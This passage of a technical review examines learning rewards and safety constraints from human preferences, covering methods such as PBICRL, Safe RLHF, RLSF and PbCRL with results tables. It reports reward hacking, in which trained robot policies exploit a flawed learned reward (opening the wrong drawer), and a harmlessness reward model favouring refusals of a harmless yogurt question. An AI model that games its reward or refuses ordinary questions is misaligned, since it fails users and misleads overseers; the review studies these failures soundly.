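| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The figures are average true returns over five seeds. IMPEC did better in every task, but the evidence is strong only for the lava task with a varying goal. Most of the difference comes from how often training fails completely. In a separate test with 25 seeds, ordinary preference learning failed six times and IMPEC twice.

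More comparisons could also make ordinary preference learning reliable, but it still sometimes failed with 900, and its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues describe these amounts as six and ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 comparisons IMPEC started with. IMPEC asked the labeller 300 questions in total, so ordinary preference learning took three and five times as much labelling.

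IMPEC chooses only among recorded runs, so it can give more weight to a rare run in which the water settled away from the goal, but it cannot help if no such run was recorded. Labelling errors may also hurt it more, because one wrong answer can imply many wrong comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

### Larger models and more varied data

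Larger reward networks did not reliably help in experiments by Tien and colleagues. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller network) but further from it on the states visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). Both networks were tiny, but recent tests with much larger models and with camera images have found related failures.

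In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. The accuracy of rewards learned from images fell from 83.3% to 16.7% for picking and from 100% to 5.3% for pulling. Accuracy so far below 50% means the rewards mostly followed the colour.

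More comparisons of the same kind made little difference. In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, ten times as many comparisons raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours only from 57.3% to 69.3%. Training on more varied tasks helped more. With images, accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 53.3% after training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, compared with 16.7% after training on two tasks.

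Hwang and colleagues also gave the learner a reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits its internal representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder, and trains the reward to account for the choice using the aligned part. When the colours were swapped, accuracy on picking rose to 96.0% with four tasks. The reasons were synthetic and correct, whereas human explanations will often be wrong. In a separate set of simulated tasks, accuracy under changed conditions correlated at 0.92 with the success of the trained policies. Comparisons that break the misleading correlation can therefore be a useful test, but someone has to suspect that correlation first.

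Reward models that score robot videos also miss bad behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human evaluators. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52–62% when it used tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues blame training data that consist mostly of successes. When they showed one model videos of failures labelled with low rewards, its accuracy on tool use and pouring improved by about 10%.

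Language models show similar gaps between test scores and training results. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was clearly better for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead if the policy's own outputs differ from the benchmark's. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to policies that refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalised the same refusals.

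A policy can also exploit a reward without discovering any new behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a large model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

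Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85.0% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures were only about 17% of all failures, so the overall rate mostly reflected easier comparisons.

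Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. If the initial policy produces a run τ with probability π₀(τ), the best policy under the penalty produces it with probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where r(τ) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all runs. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, so both types were bound to increase.

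Before training, a designer can run the initial policy, have someone label its failures, and check whether any type of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. This check was right in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made the prediction before training in seven of them. It covers only failures that the initial policy already produces, so it would miss a failure like Reacher's spinning arm if that behaviour first appeared during training.

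## Finding a constraint from ranked groups of demonstrations (PBICRL)

A reward network with dozens of inputs can fit a ranking for many wrong reasons. A designer can reduce this freedom by writing down the easy part of the objective and learning only the rest. For a delivery robot, speed may be easy to define, but the places it must avoid may not be. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning divides the objective this way. It usually assumes that the designer knows the task reward, and it looks for constraints that explain why an expert did not collect more of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert on a grid who takes a detour to the goal instead of a shorter, direct path. The algorithm infers that the direct path crosses a forbidden region, plans a new path around it, and repeats these steps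 until its path matches the expert's.

Most of these methods learn from experts who obey the constraints. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, can learn a constraint only if no demonstration violates it. Papadimitriou and Brown's *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) instead uses violations as evidence. Its method, PBICRL (Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning), needs demonstrations that a person has sorted into groups from best to worst.

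### A known reward with unknown penalties

PBICRL describes each state s by a list of features φ_j(s), such as the distance to the goal or a 1 if the robot is inside a certain region and a 0 if it is outside. The reward is

r(s) = Σ_j (n_j + c_j p_j) φ_j(s).

The designer knows the weights n_j, which define the task. PBICRL has to find the penalty weights p_j and the switches c_j, each of which is 1 if feature j is a constraint and 0 if it is not. A switch lets the algorithm remove a penalty in one step, whereas adjusting the penalty weight by small random amounts would almost never make it exactly zero. The switches don't allow any new reward functions, since a penalty weight of zero has the same effect as a switch that is turned off.

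In one of the paper's tests, a point moves across a plane towards a goal. Each step before it arrives carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if the step is in an orange region or 100 if it is in a red region. Suppose the direct route spends three steps in the orange region, which adds a penalty of 30. If we ignore a small reward for being close to the goal, the best policy goes round when the detour adds 20 steps and cuts through when it adds 40. If the three steps were in the red region, the best policy would cut through only if the detour added more than 300 steps.

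Papadimitriou and Brown call such constraints soft because a policy can violate them and incur a penalty. Liu and colleagues use "soft" for a limit on the expected total cost. The two ideas are related because a standard way to solve a constrained problem is to maximise r − λc, where c is the safety cost and λ is a multiplier. With the right λ, the penalty has the same effect as the limit, but the right λ depends on the task. If the penalty for delay in the example doubled to 2 per step, the 20-step detour would incur a penalty of 40, and the best policy would now cut through the orange region for a penalty of 30. A limit on total cost would still rule out the same policies as before.

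Treating a constraint as part of the reward does not necessarily hurt performance. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) found that a simplified method matched or outperformed more complex ones on a set of simulated control tasks.

### From sorted groups to comparisons

A person who sorts demonstrations into good, acceptable and dangerous groups makes one decision per demonstration. PBICRL turns these groups into pairwise comparisons by ranking every demonstration in a better group above every demonstration in a worse one, and it makes no comparisons within a group. With three groups of 60, 180 decisions produce 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons.

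The comparisons are not independent, though. If the person puts one good demonstration in the worst group by mistake, that reverses 60 comparisons with the middle group. PBICRL multiplies the probabilities of all the comparisons as if each were a separate judgement, so it will tend to be more confident than 180 decisions justify.

Each comparison uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the average reward per step in place of the return. This makes trajectories of different lengths easier to compare, because a constant added to every step's reward cancels out even when the lengths differ. Averaging also reduces the effect of brief violations in long trajectories. Three steps in the orange region lower the average by 1 in a run of 30 steps, but by only 0.1 in a run of 300. If a robot works for hours, a single collision might hardly affect its average.

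### Why an order misses severity

Papadimitriou and Brown use a three-by-three grid to illustrate a further problem. Grey squares are fine, orange ones are bad, and red ones are slightly worse than orange. One path uses only grey squares, one passes through orange, and one passes through red. The learner is told that the grey path beats the orange one, the orange path beats the red one, and the grey path beats the red one. They fitted penalties to these comparisons 100 times, and the averages did not show that the grey path is far better than the other two.

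The cause is the bias toward equal gaps that Chen and colleagues found in D-REX's loss. If the scores of the grey and red paths are fixed 6 apart, the formula puts the orange path's score halfway between them, so both gaps are 3. The person may believe the first gap is twice the second, which would make the gaps 4 and 2, but the ranking would be the same either way.

PBICRL corrects this with a margin. If A comes from group k and B from a worse group l, the probability that A ranks higher becomes

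P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(r̄(A) − r̄(B)) − m_kl),

where r̄ is the average reward per step, β controls how closely choices follow the scores, and m_kl is the margin between the two groups. With a margin of 2, the better demonstration must lead by 2 more than before to reach the same probability (taking β as 1). In the grid example, let g be the gap between grey and orange. With a margin of 2 on that comparison and none on the next, the part of the likelihood that depends on g is

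σ(g − 2) · σ(6 − g),

which is largest when g − 2 = 6 − g. The gaps are then 4 and 2, as the person wanted.

The same margin would give gaps of 6 and 4 if the grey and red paths were 10 apart, so the margin alone does not determine the ratio. The person using PBICRL therefore specifies the ratio, and the algorithm searches for margins that produce it. It tries a set of candidate values, infers the constraints for each, computes the average reward of every group under those constraints, and keeps the margins that come closest to producing the specified ratio.

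The ratio gives information about size that the ranking does not contain. "Red is worse than orange" is true whether red means a scratch or a broken arm. Repeated choices between the same pair could reveal the size, but *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that real preference data sets usually contain only one comparison per pair. Sorted groups have the same limitation, because each demonstration is sorted only once.

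Asking people for sizes has drawbacks. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found in a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk that comparisons were less noisy than numerical scores and typically faster to collect, although each one usually carried less information. PBICRL needs only a ratio for the groups as a whole, which keeps the extra work small, but an error in that ratio affects every comparison between the groups. Apart from adding margins, PBICRL also leaves the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged, and Li and colleagues argue that this formula underestimates risk when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

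### Sampling possible constraints

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, had already inferred a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible constraints given the data. PBICRL estimates its posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time on explanations that fit the data better. The walk starts from random penalties and switches. At each step, the algorithm

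1. picks a feature at random,
2. either flips its switch or adds a small random number to its penalty,
3. computes the likelihood, which is the probability of all the comparisons under the new values,
4. keeps the new values if the likelihood has risen, and otherwise keeps them with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.

A change that halves the likelihood is accepted half the time. After 400,000 steps, PBICRL returns the best values it tried. The spread of the values along the walk also indicates how uncertain each penalty is, and Papadimitriou and Brown suggest using it to decide which question to ask a person next. They report only the best values in their experiments, so they do not test whether the spread is a reliable sign of uncertainty.

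Most earlier methods have to train a new policy each time they revise the constraints, but PBICRL never trains one during inference. If the features are fixed, it has to compute the average of each feature over each demonstration only once, and checking a new set of penalties then takes a few multiplications.

The acceptance rule in step 4 omits the prior, the probability assigned to each constraint before seeing the data. This is equivalent to treating all constraints as equally plausible beforehand. As *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the posterior is then proportional to the likelihood, so only the data distinguish one constraint from another.

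### Two regions with different penalties

In the point-mass test, PBICRL received the true task weights and had to find the penalties of −10 and −100. A trained policy produced the demonstrations, 60 in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad). Papadimitriou and Brown compared PBICRL with the method behind Bayesian REX, which has penalties but no switches or margins.

Even without margins, PBICRL identified the two constraints and gave them penalties fairly close to the true ones. The older method also penalized the two features that were not constraints. One of these features equals 1 at every step until the point reaches the goal. Its average is close to 1 in every demonstration, so a weight on it shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on the comparisons. This may be why the older method wrongly penalized it.

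The red region's penalty was still too mild. If only the worst demonstrations enter that region, a larger red penalty never makes any comparison less probable, so the ranking can set a lower limit on the penalty but not an upper one. Papadimitriou and Brown then told the method that the gap between the second and third groups was about four times the gap between the first and second. Tuning gave margins of 0 between the first and second groups, 2.9 between the second and third, and 6.0 between the first and third, and the inferred penalties improved markedly.

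Papadimitriou and Brown took that factor of four from the groups' average rewards under the true penalties, not from a person's judgment, so the test shows what margins can do when the severity judgments are accurate. A person would also have to judge whole demonstrations instead of regions. The red penalty is ten times the orange one, but the gap between groups also depends on how long each demonstration stays in each region.

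The second test used Fetch-Reach, a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target near two box-shaped regions with penalties of −20 and −100. The two gaps between neighbouring groups were about equal, although one penalty was five times the other. Tuning gave margins of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5. On their project page, Papadimitriou and Brown show that policies trained with PBICRL's penalties entered the forbidden regions less than policies trained with the older method's.

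In both tests, the designer had already drawn the regions and given each one its own feature. PBICRL had to learn which regions mattered and how much, but not where their edges were.

### Locating an edge

In two further tests, PBICRL had to infer where the constrained region began. The constraint feature is 1 if the robot's forward position z is at or beyond an unknown limit ϑ, and 0 otherwise. HalfCheetah incurred a penalty of 50 at every step with z ≥ 8, and Ant incurred a penalty of 100 at every step with z ≥ 10. The task reward was 20 per unit of forward movement, minus a small deduction for large actions. The soft penalty acted as a ban in practice, because HalfCheetah would have to advance 2.5 units in a single step to offset a penalty of 50. In the plot published by Papadimitriou and Brown, the positions visited in 500-step runs extend to at most about 68, an average of less than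 0.14 units per step.

PBICRL learned from 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations for each robot. The comparison method was inverse constraint learning (ICL), from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the mean squared distance between the true and inferred limits over five runs, along with its square root, which shows the typical size of the error.

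| Robot | True limit | PBICRL, squared error | PBICRL, typical miss | ICL, squared error | ICL, typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.073 | 0.27 | 69.74 | 8.35 |
| Ant | 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 103.37 | 10.17 |

ICL's errors are slightly larger than the distance from zero to the true limit. This fits Papadimitriou and Brown's explanation that ICL tended to put the limit close to where the robots started. A robot that obeyed such a limit would hardly move.

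The comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm is better, because the two methods received different information. PBICRL was given labels for which runs were bad, while ICL received no labelled violations, only 200 runs that all counted as good even though some crossed the limit. ICL alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and raising the cost of whatever that policy does differently from the expert, so it depends on the expert being close to optimal. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, it would learn a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. On four simpler tasks, they found that it recovered constraints close to the true ones, although they measured error in the constraint's value, not its position.

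A fairer comparison would have been with a method that used the same labels, such as one that set the limit at the furthest point any good run reached. Papadimitriou and Brown don't report such a comparison.

PBICRL was also faster than ICL, taking about 55 minutes on HalfCheetah compared with 5.7 hours. Papadimitriou and Brown's figures give a speedup of 6.3 times on HalfCheetah and 7.2 times on Ant, though they call it an order of magnitude.

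The number of demonstrations matters a great deal. The next table gives PBICRL's mean squared error for different group sizes.

| Demonstrations per group | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.68 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

The HalfCheetah figure for 20 demonstrations has a standard deviation of 98.68 over five runs. Four accurate runs and one that missed by 15 or 16 units would produce roughly these numbers. If that happened, a user who ran PBICRL once on the small data set would usually get an accurate constraint, but occasionally one that allowed the robot to go about three times as far as it should.

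### What holds the limit in place

To see which demonstrations determine the inferred limit, suppose a robot advances one unit per step and the true limit is position 8. A good run visits positions 1 to 7. One bad run stops at 9 and another at 12. Every step earns the same task reward, so only the penalty can explain why the good run ranks higher.

A limit below 7 would also penalise the good run, which makes the ranking harder to explain. A limit of 11 would leave the run to 9 unpenalised, so the formula would give the good run only an even chance of ranking above it. The limit therefore belongs between 7, where the longest good run ends, and 9, where the shortest violation ends.

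Within the range, the comparisons cannot determine the true limit. Any value between 7 and 8 gives the same likelihood, because no run has a recorded position there. A limit of 9 with a penalty of 100 fits slightly better than the true limit of 8 with a penalty of 50. The run to 9 then has one penalised step instead of two, but the penalty is doubled, so its average is unchanged. The run to 12 has four penalised steps instead of five, so with the doubled penalty its average falls further below the good run's.

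If the run to 9 were missing, the range would extend to 12. A violation that goes far past the limit shows that a limit lies somewhere along its path, but gives little information about where. PBICRL's small errors on HalfCheetah and Ant therefore depend on having good runs that came close to the limit and violations beyond it. More demonstrations tend to narrow the range, which is consistent with the fall in error in the table above. The tests measure interpolation, the ability to place a limit between known good and known bad examples.

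### When no demonstration crosses the limit

Now suppose that nobody is willing to cross the limit at 8, and the furthest demonstration stops at 6. Let f_A(ϑ) be the fraction of steps in trajectory A at or beyond a candidate limit ϑ, and let n̄(A) be its average task reward, which the designer knows. Its average total reward is

r̄(A) = n̄(A) + c · p · f_A(ϑ).

For every ϑ above 6, f_A(ϑ) is zero in every demonstration. The penalty term disappears, and the probability of each comparison becomes

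P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(n̄(A) − n̄(B)) − m_kl),

which does not contain ϑ at all. A limit at 7 has exactly the same likelihood as a limit at 8 or at 80, and the same likelihood as having no limit. The size of the penalty has dropped out too. Margins can't help, because they are the same for every ϑ, and neither can a thousand further demonstrations that also stop at 6.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Where the likelihood is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the prior, so the designer's choice of prior determines the estimate. If a designer assumes that a limit exists and is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 20, the average estimate is 13. With the same demonstrations but a range of 6 to 100, the average is 53.

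PBICRL has no explicit prior, which makes the result even less meaningful. A uniform distribution over an infinite line does not add up to 1, so there is no proper posterior for the random walk to estimate. Because the likelihoods being compared are equal, the acceptance rule keeps every change and the limit drifts. Under the published settings, if a third of the 400,000 steps alter the limit, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, it will typically drift by roughly 0.5 × √133,333 ≈ 180 units unless it moves back among the demonstrations. (Read literally, the pseudocode never reaches the step that alters the limit, which is presumably a misprint.) The value PBICRL returned would depend on the random seed and the length of the run.

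The argument also applies to regions that the designer has already drawn, because demonstrations that all avoid a region contain no information about how bad it is to enter. If no demonstration enters the red region of the point-mass test, the red feature is zero everywhere in the data. Penalties of −10 and −100 then fit equally well, and so does a bonus of 100, since the sampler does not require penalties to be negative.

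PBICRL's tests do not cover this situation, because each test included demonstrations that broke the constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown have published their code and demonstrations, so other researchers could repeat the HalfCheetah test without the runs that pass 8. Recording violations like these is harmless in a simulator, but with a physical robot or a car, someone would have to cause real ones.

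## Comparing costs against a safety budget (PbCRL)

PBICRL learns a fixed penalty for each violation, but many safety rules instead set a budget for the expected total cost. To check such a rule, a learner needs to know how large the costs are on average, which it can't learn from comparisons alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, by Li and colleagues, introduces PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), which combines comparisons with anchor labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. PbCRL also changes the loss function to make the learned cost less likely to underestimate the true average.

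### A correct order with the wrong average

Suppose a delivery robot's policy produces three runs equally often, with true safety costs of 5, 10 and 60, and the budget is 20. The average cost is 25, so the policy is over budget. A learned cost function that places the budget at 0 might give the three runs costs of −3, −1 and 2. These costs rank the runs correctly and put only the third over budget, as they should. But their average is −0.67, so the policy appears to be within budget.

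More labels of the same kind would not expose the error. If the third run's true cost were 30 instead of 60, the average would be 15 and the policy would be within budget. Even a perfect labeller would give the same answers in both cases, because the third run would still be the most dangerous and the only one over budget.

Li and colleagues argue that the error is usually an underestimate. One accident often leads to others, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be near more hazards. A few runs therefore have very high costs, which gives the true distribution a heavy right tail. Costs learned with the Bradley-Terry formula tend to be more symmetric. The formula does not require symmetry, but its loss does little to separate very high costs from moderately high ones. If an unsafe run already has a learned cost of 5, the model gives a 99.3% probability that it is unsafe,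 and raising the cost to 50 would barely reduce the loss.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Safe RLHF, the language-model method by Dai and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine comparisons with anchor labels. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. If h is the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one, the loss for that pair is

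−log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s_h C(h)) − log σ(s_l C(l)),

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two costs in the right order, and the other two put each cost on the correct side of zero.

The cost model from the final round of training ordered 74.17% of test pairs correctly and classified 85.88% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. During reinforcement learning, a multiplier raises the penalty for harm when the average learned cost is over the limit and lowers it when the average is within the limit. After three rounds, each with new prompts and labels, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses harmful, down from 53.08%. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost with the output of a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less, which suggests the comparisons supplied useful information about degrees of harm.

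Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons can outweigh the labels. A set of K responses has K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so five responses have five labels and ten comparisons. In their example, both responses are safe, but one is slightly more harmful. They fix the safer response's cost at −0.9 and count twice as many comparisons as labels. The best-fitting cost for the other response is then about 0.1, which marks it as unsafe.

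Unlike this example, the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both labels with every comparison. With equal counts, the best cost for the second response is −0.45, and the model correctly treats that response as safe. Training could also reduce the conflict by lowering the first response's cost, which the example holds fixed.

Pandit and colleagues have stronger evidence that the cost model makes mistakes in practice. It gave a positive cost of 0.80 to a harmless reply that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith. They attribute such errors to the model's sensitivity to particular words, and propose a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. They acknowledge that these labels do not capture degrees of harm.

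### RLSF and the cause of its caution

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), which learns a cost for robots and simulated cars. An evaluator watches a trajectory, divides it into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Each step has a true cost of 0 or 1, and the learner knows the budget. RLSF does not compare trajectories, although Li and colleagues describe it as a Bradley-Terry method.

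A natural model multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe to get the probability that the segment is safe. Over long segments, this product becomes too small for stable training. For example, 200 steps that are each safe with probability 0.95 have a product of about 0.00004. RLSF instead gives each step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With ideal training, the estimated probability that a step is safe is

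p(s, a) = g(s, a) / (g(s, a) + b(s, a)),

where g and b measure how often that state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if p is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

This rule can assign a cost to harmless steps. Suppose every run starts in the same place and 60% of runs later become unsafe. If the evaluator labels whole runs, the starting step has p = 0.4, so its cost is 1. If the labels are correct, the rule never treats an unsafe step as safe, because an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment. The learned total is therefore never below the true total, so a policy that satisfies the budget under the learned cost also satisfies it under the true cost.

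The guarantee assumes that every state and action appears in the labelled data. For a step that never appears, g and b are both zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but need more labels. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step individually in their Goal and Push navigation tasks, because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. In Goal, RLSF reached a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08 with a budget of 40. The best of several runs that used the true cost reached a return of 26.16 and a cost of 34.19. For longer segments, Chirra and colleagues tried adding a constant to the budget to offset the caution. This improved performance in the one task they tested, but the safety guarantee fails if the constant exceeds the overestimate, and a user can't measure the overestimate in advance.

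### PbCRL's imaginary trajectory and dead zone

PbCRL uses both kinds of feedback, and the learner does not know the budget. Like Dai and colleagues, Li and colleagues treat a safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory on the boundary, whose true cost is exactly the budget d and whose learned cost is 0. The probability that a real trajectory A is safe is then σ(−C(A)). This places the budget at 0 on the learned scale but does not determine how far above it a dangerous trajectory should lie.

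PbCRL's main change is to require a wider separation for unsafe trajectories. For these, it replaces the usual loss, −log σ(C(A)), with

−log σ(C(A) − δ),

where δ is a positive number. The interval from 0 to δ is called the dead zone, and the loss pushes unsafe trajectories beyond it. For an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1, the upward push on the cost during training is 0.269 under the usual loss and 0.5 when δ = 1. This is similar to PBICRL's margins between groups, except that one side of the comparison is the imaginary trajectory.

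Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of every unsafe trajectory, and conclude that it gives the learned distribution a heavier right tail. The proof considers the safety label's effect on one trajectory's cost at a time. It leaves out the pairwise comparisons and the fact that changing a network's weights affects many trajectories at once.

Even in this simplified setting, the theorem does not show that the new tail matches the true one. Each training step of size η changes the cost of an unsafe trajectory from C to C + η(1 − σ(C)) without a dead zone, and to C + η(1 − σ(C − δ)) with one. Subtracting δ from the second cost gives a shifted cost that follows the first rule but starts δ lower. The shifted cost stays below the cost without a dead zone, so the dead zone raises the cost by less than δ at every stage of training.

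In the three-run example, δ = 1 could therefore raise the last learned cost from 2 to at most 3. The learned average would still be below zero, although the true average is over budget. A larger δ could correct this error, but if the third run's true cost were 30, the same correction would wrongly rule out a safe policy. Whether the dead zone gives a better average depends on its width, which the theorem doesn't determine.

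Li and colleagues tested four widths on two navigation tasks. Each cell gives the return, followed by the true cost.

| Initial δ | Goal, budget 20 | Push, budget 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 / 28.05 | 4.15 / 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 / 27.46 | 3.81 / 40.26 |
| 1 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 / 16.49 | 2.96 / 30.91 |

A width of 1 worked well in both tasks, but Li and colleagues used the true costs to identify it as the best choice. A user without those costs could not make this comparison.

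An alternative is to keep the usual loss and train with a stricter budget. Li and colleagues tried budgets of 18, 15 and 10 in Goal. The true cost fell, but they report a worse trade-off between return and safety than with PbCRL. They also object that if the budget is implicit in the labels, the user would not know what number to lower. Choosing δ presents a similar difficulty, which PbCRL tries to reduce by adjusting δ during policy training.

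### The variance term and fresh labels

PbCRL adds another term to the loss to make the learned costs more varied:

−ζ · Var(C) / H.

Here Var(C) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of trajectories, H is the entropy of the preference labels (a measure of how mixed they are), and ζ sets the strength of the term. If all trajectories have nearly the same cost, the policy gets little information about which behaviour to avoid. Li and colleagues support the term by showing that an upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient rises with the variance.

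A higher upper limit does not guarantee a larger or more useful gradient. Doubling every learned cost quadruples the variance but leaves the order and the safe or unsafe classifications unchanged. The evidence for the term is therefore mainly experimental. In Goal, removing it hardly changed the final true cost (18.4 instead of 18.5), but it lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7 and raised the cost halfway through training from 18.4 to 24.8. A weight ten times the chosen one made training unstable and reduced the return to 6.5.

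PbCRL trains its cost model in two stages. In the robot experiments, it first used 18,000 labelled queries about recorded trajectories, then 2,000 more about trajectories from the policy being trained. With each batch of new labels, it compares the predicted share of unsafe trajectories with the share the labeller reports. If the model predicts 20% and the labeller reports 30%, the model is underestimating risk and δ should increase.

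Matching these shares does not ensure the right average cost. Suppose the budget is 20 and a policy produces 100 trajectories, of which 70 cost 10 each and 30 cost 21 each. Then 30% are unsafe, but the average cost is 13.3. If the unsafe ones cost 60 each instead, the share is the same but the average is 25. PbCRL would get the same signal in both cases, although only the first policy is within budget.

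The fresh labels still help because the policy can move away from the behaviour in the original data. A version without the second stage exceeded the safety budget in both tasks where Li and colleagues tested it, with costs of 22.70 in Goal (budget 20) and 37.48 in Push (budget 35). The full method reduced these to 18.50 and 34.86. On a physical robot, however, collecting fresh labels would mean running a partly trained policy that could act unsafely.

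### Six robot tasks

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks with built-in safety costs. In three locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends above a speed limit. In three navigation tasks, a small robot must reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the correct button (Button), and it incurs a cost of 1 for each collision.

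The experiments compare PbCRL with RLSF and with a version of Safe RLHF's cost learning adapted to robots. This version, labeled plain Bradley-Terry in the table, uses comparisons and anchor labels but no dead zone or variance term. An agent trained on the true cost serves as a reference. Each cell gives the average return and then the average true cost, both over five seeds.

| Task and budget | True cost | Plain Bradley-Terry | PbCRL | RLSF |
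|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 |
| Goal, 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push, 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
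| Button, 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

The navigation tasks provide the clearest evidence for PbCRL. The plain method exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%, while PbCRL's average cost stayed within it in all three tasks. This reduced the return by only 3% to 4% in Goal and Button, but by 22% in Push. PbCRL's average cost in Push was also only 0.14 below the budget and varied by about 3 between seeds, so some of the trained policies probably exceeded the budget.

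The locomotion results are mixed. In Walker2d, the plain method stayed within budget and earned a higher return than PbCRL. In HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it exceeded the budget by less than 1, but its cost varied by about 2 between seeds, so these results are weak evidence that the plain method underestimates cost. The cascade of accidents that Li and colleagues describe also seems more likely among obstacles than in a task with a speed limit.

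All six tasks were repeated with a safety budget of 20. The plain method exceeded the budget in every task, and PbCRL exceeded it slightly in two, with costs of 20.25 in HalfCheetah and 20.66 in Push. RLSF stayed within the budget in every task but had the lowest return in each.

RLSF's low returns are consistent with its tendency to treat safe steps as dangerous. In Goal, its average learned cost was 89.52, while the true cost was 8.20. Li and colleagues attribute this overestimate to labels that cover whole trajectories. Chirra and colleagues had used step-by-step labels in Goal for this reason, and their policy achieved a return close to that of an agent given the true cost. The low scores in the table therefore reflect RLSF's performance with coarse labels, and are weaker evidence of its performance with the detailed labels it was designed to use in such tasks.

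### Testing the explanation

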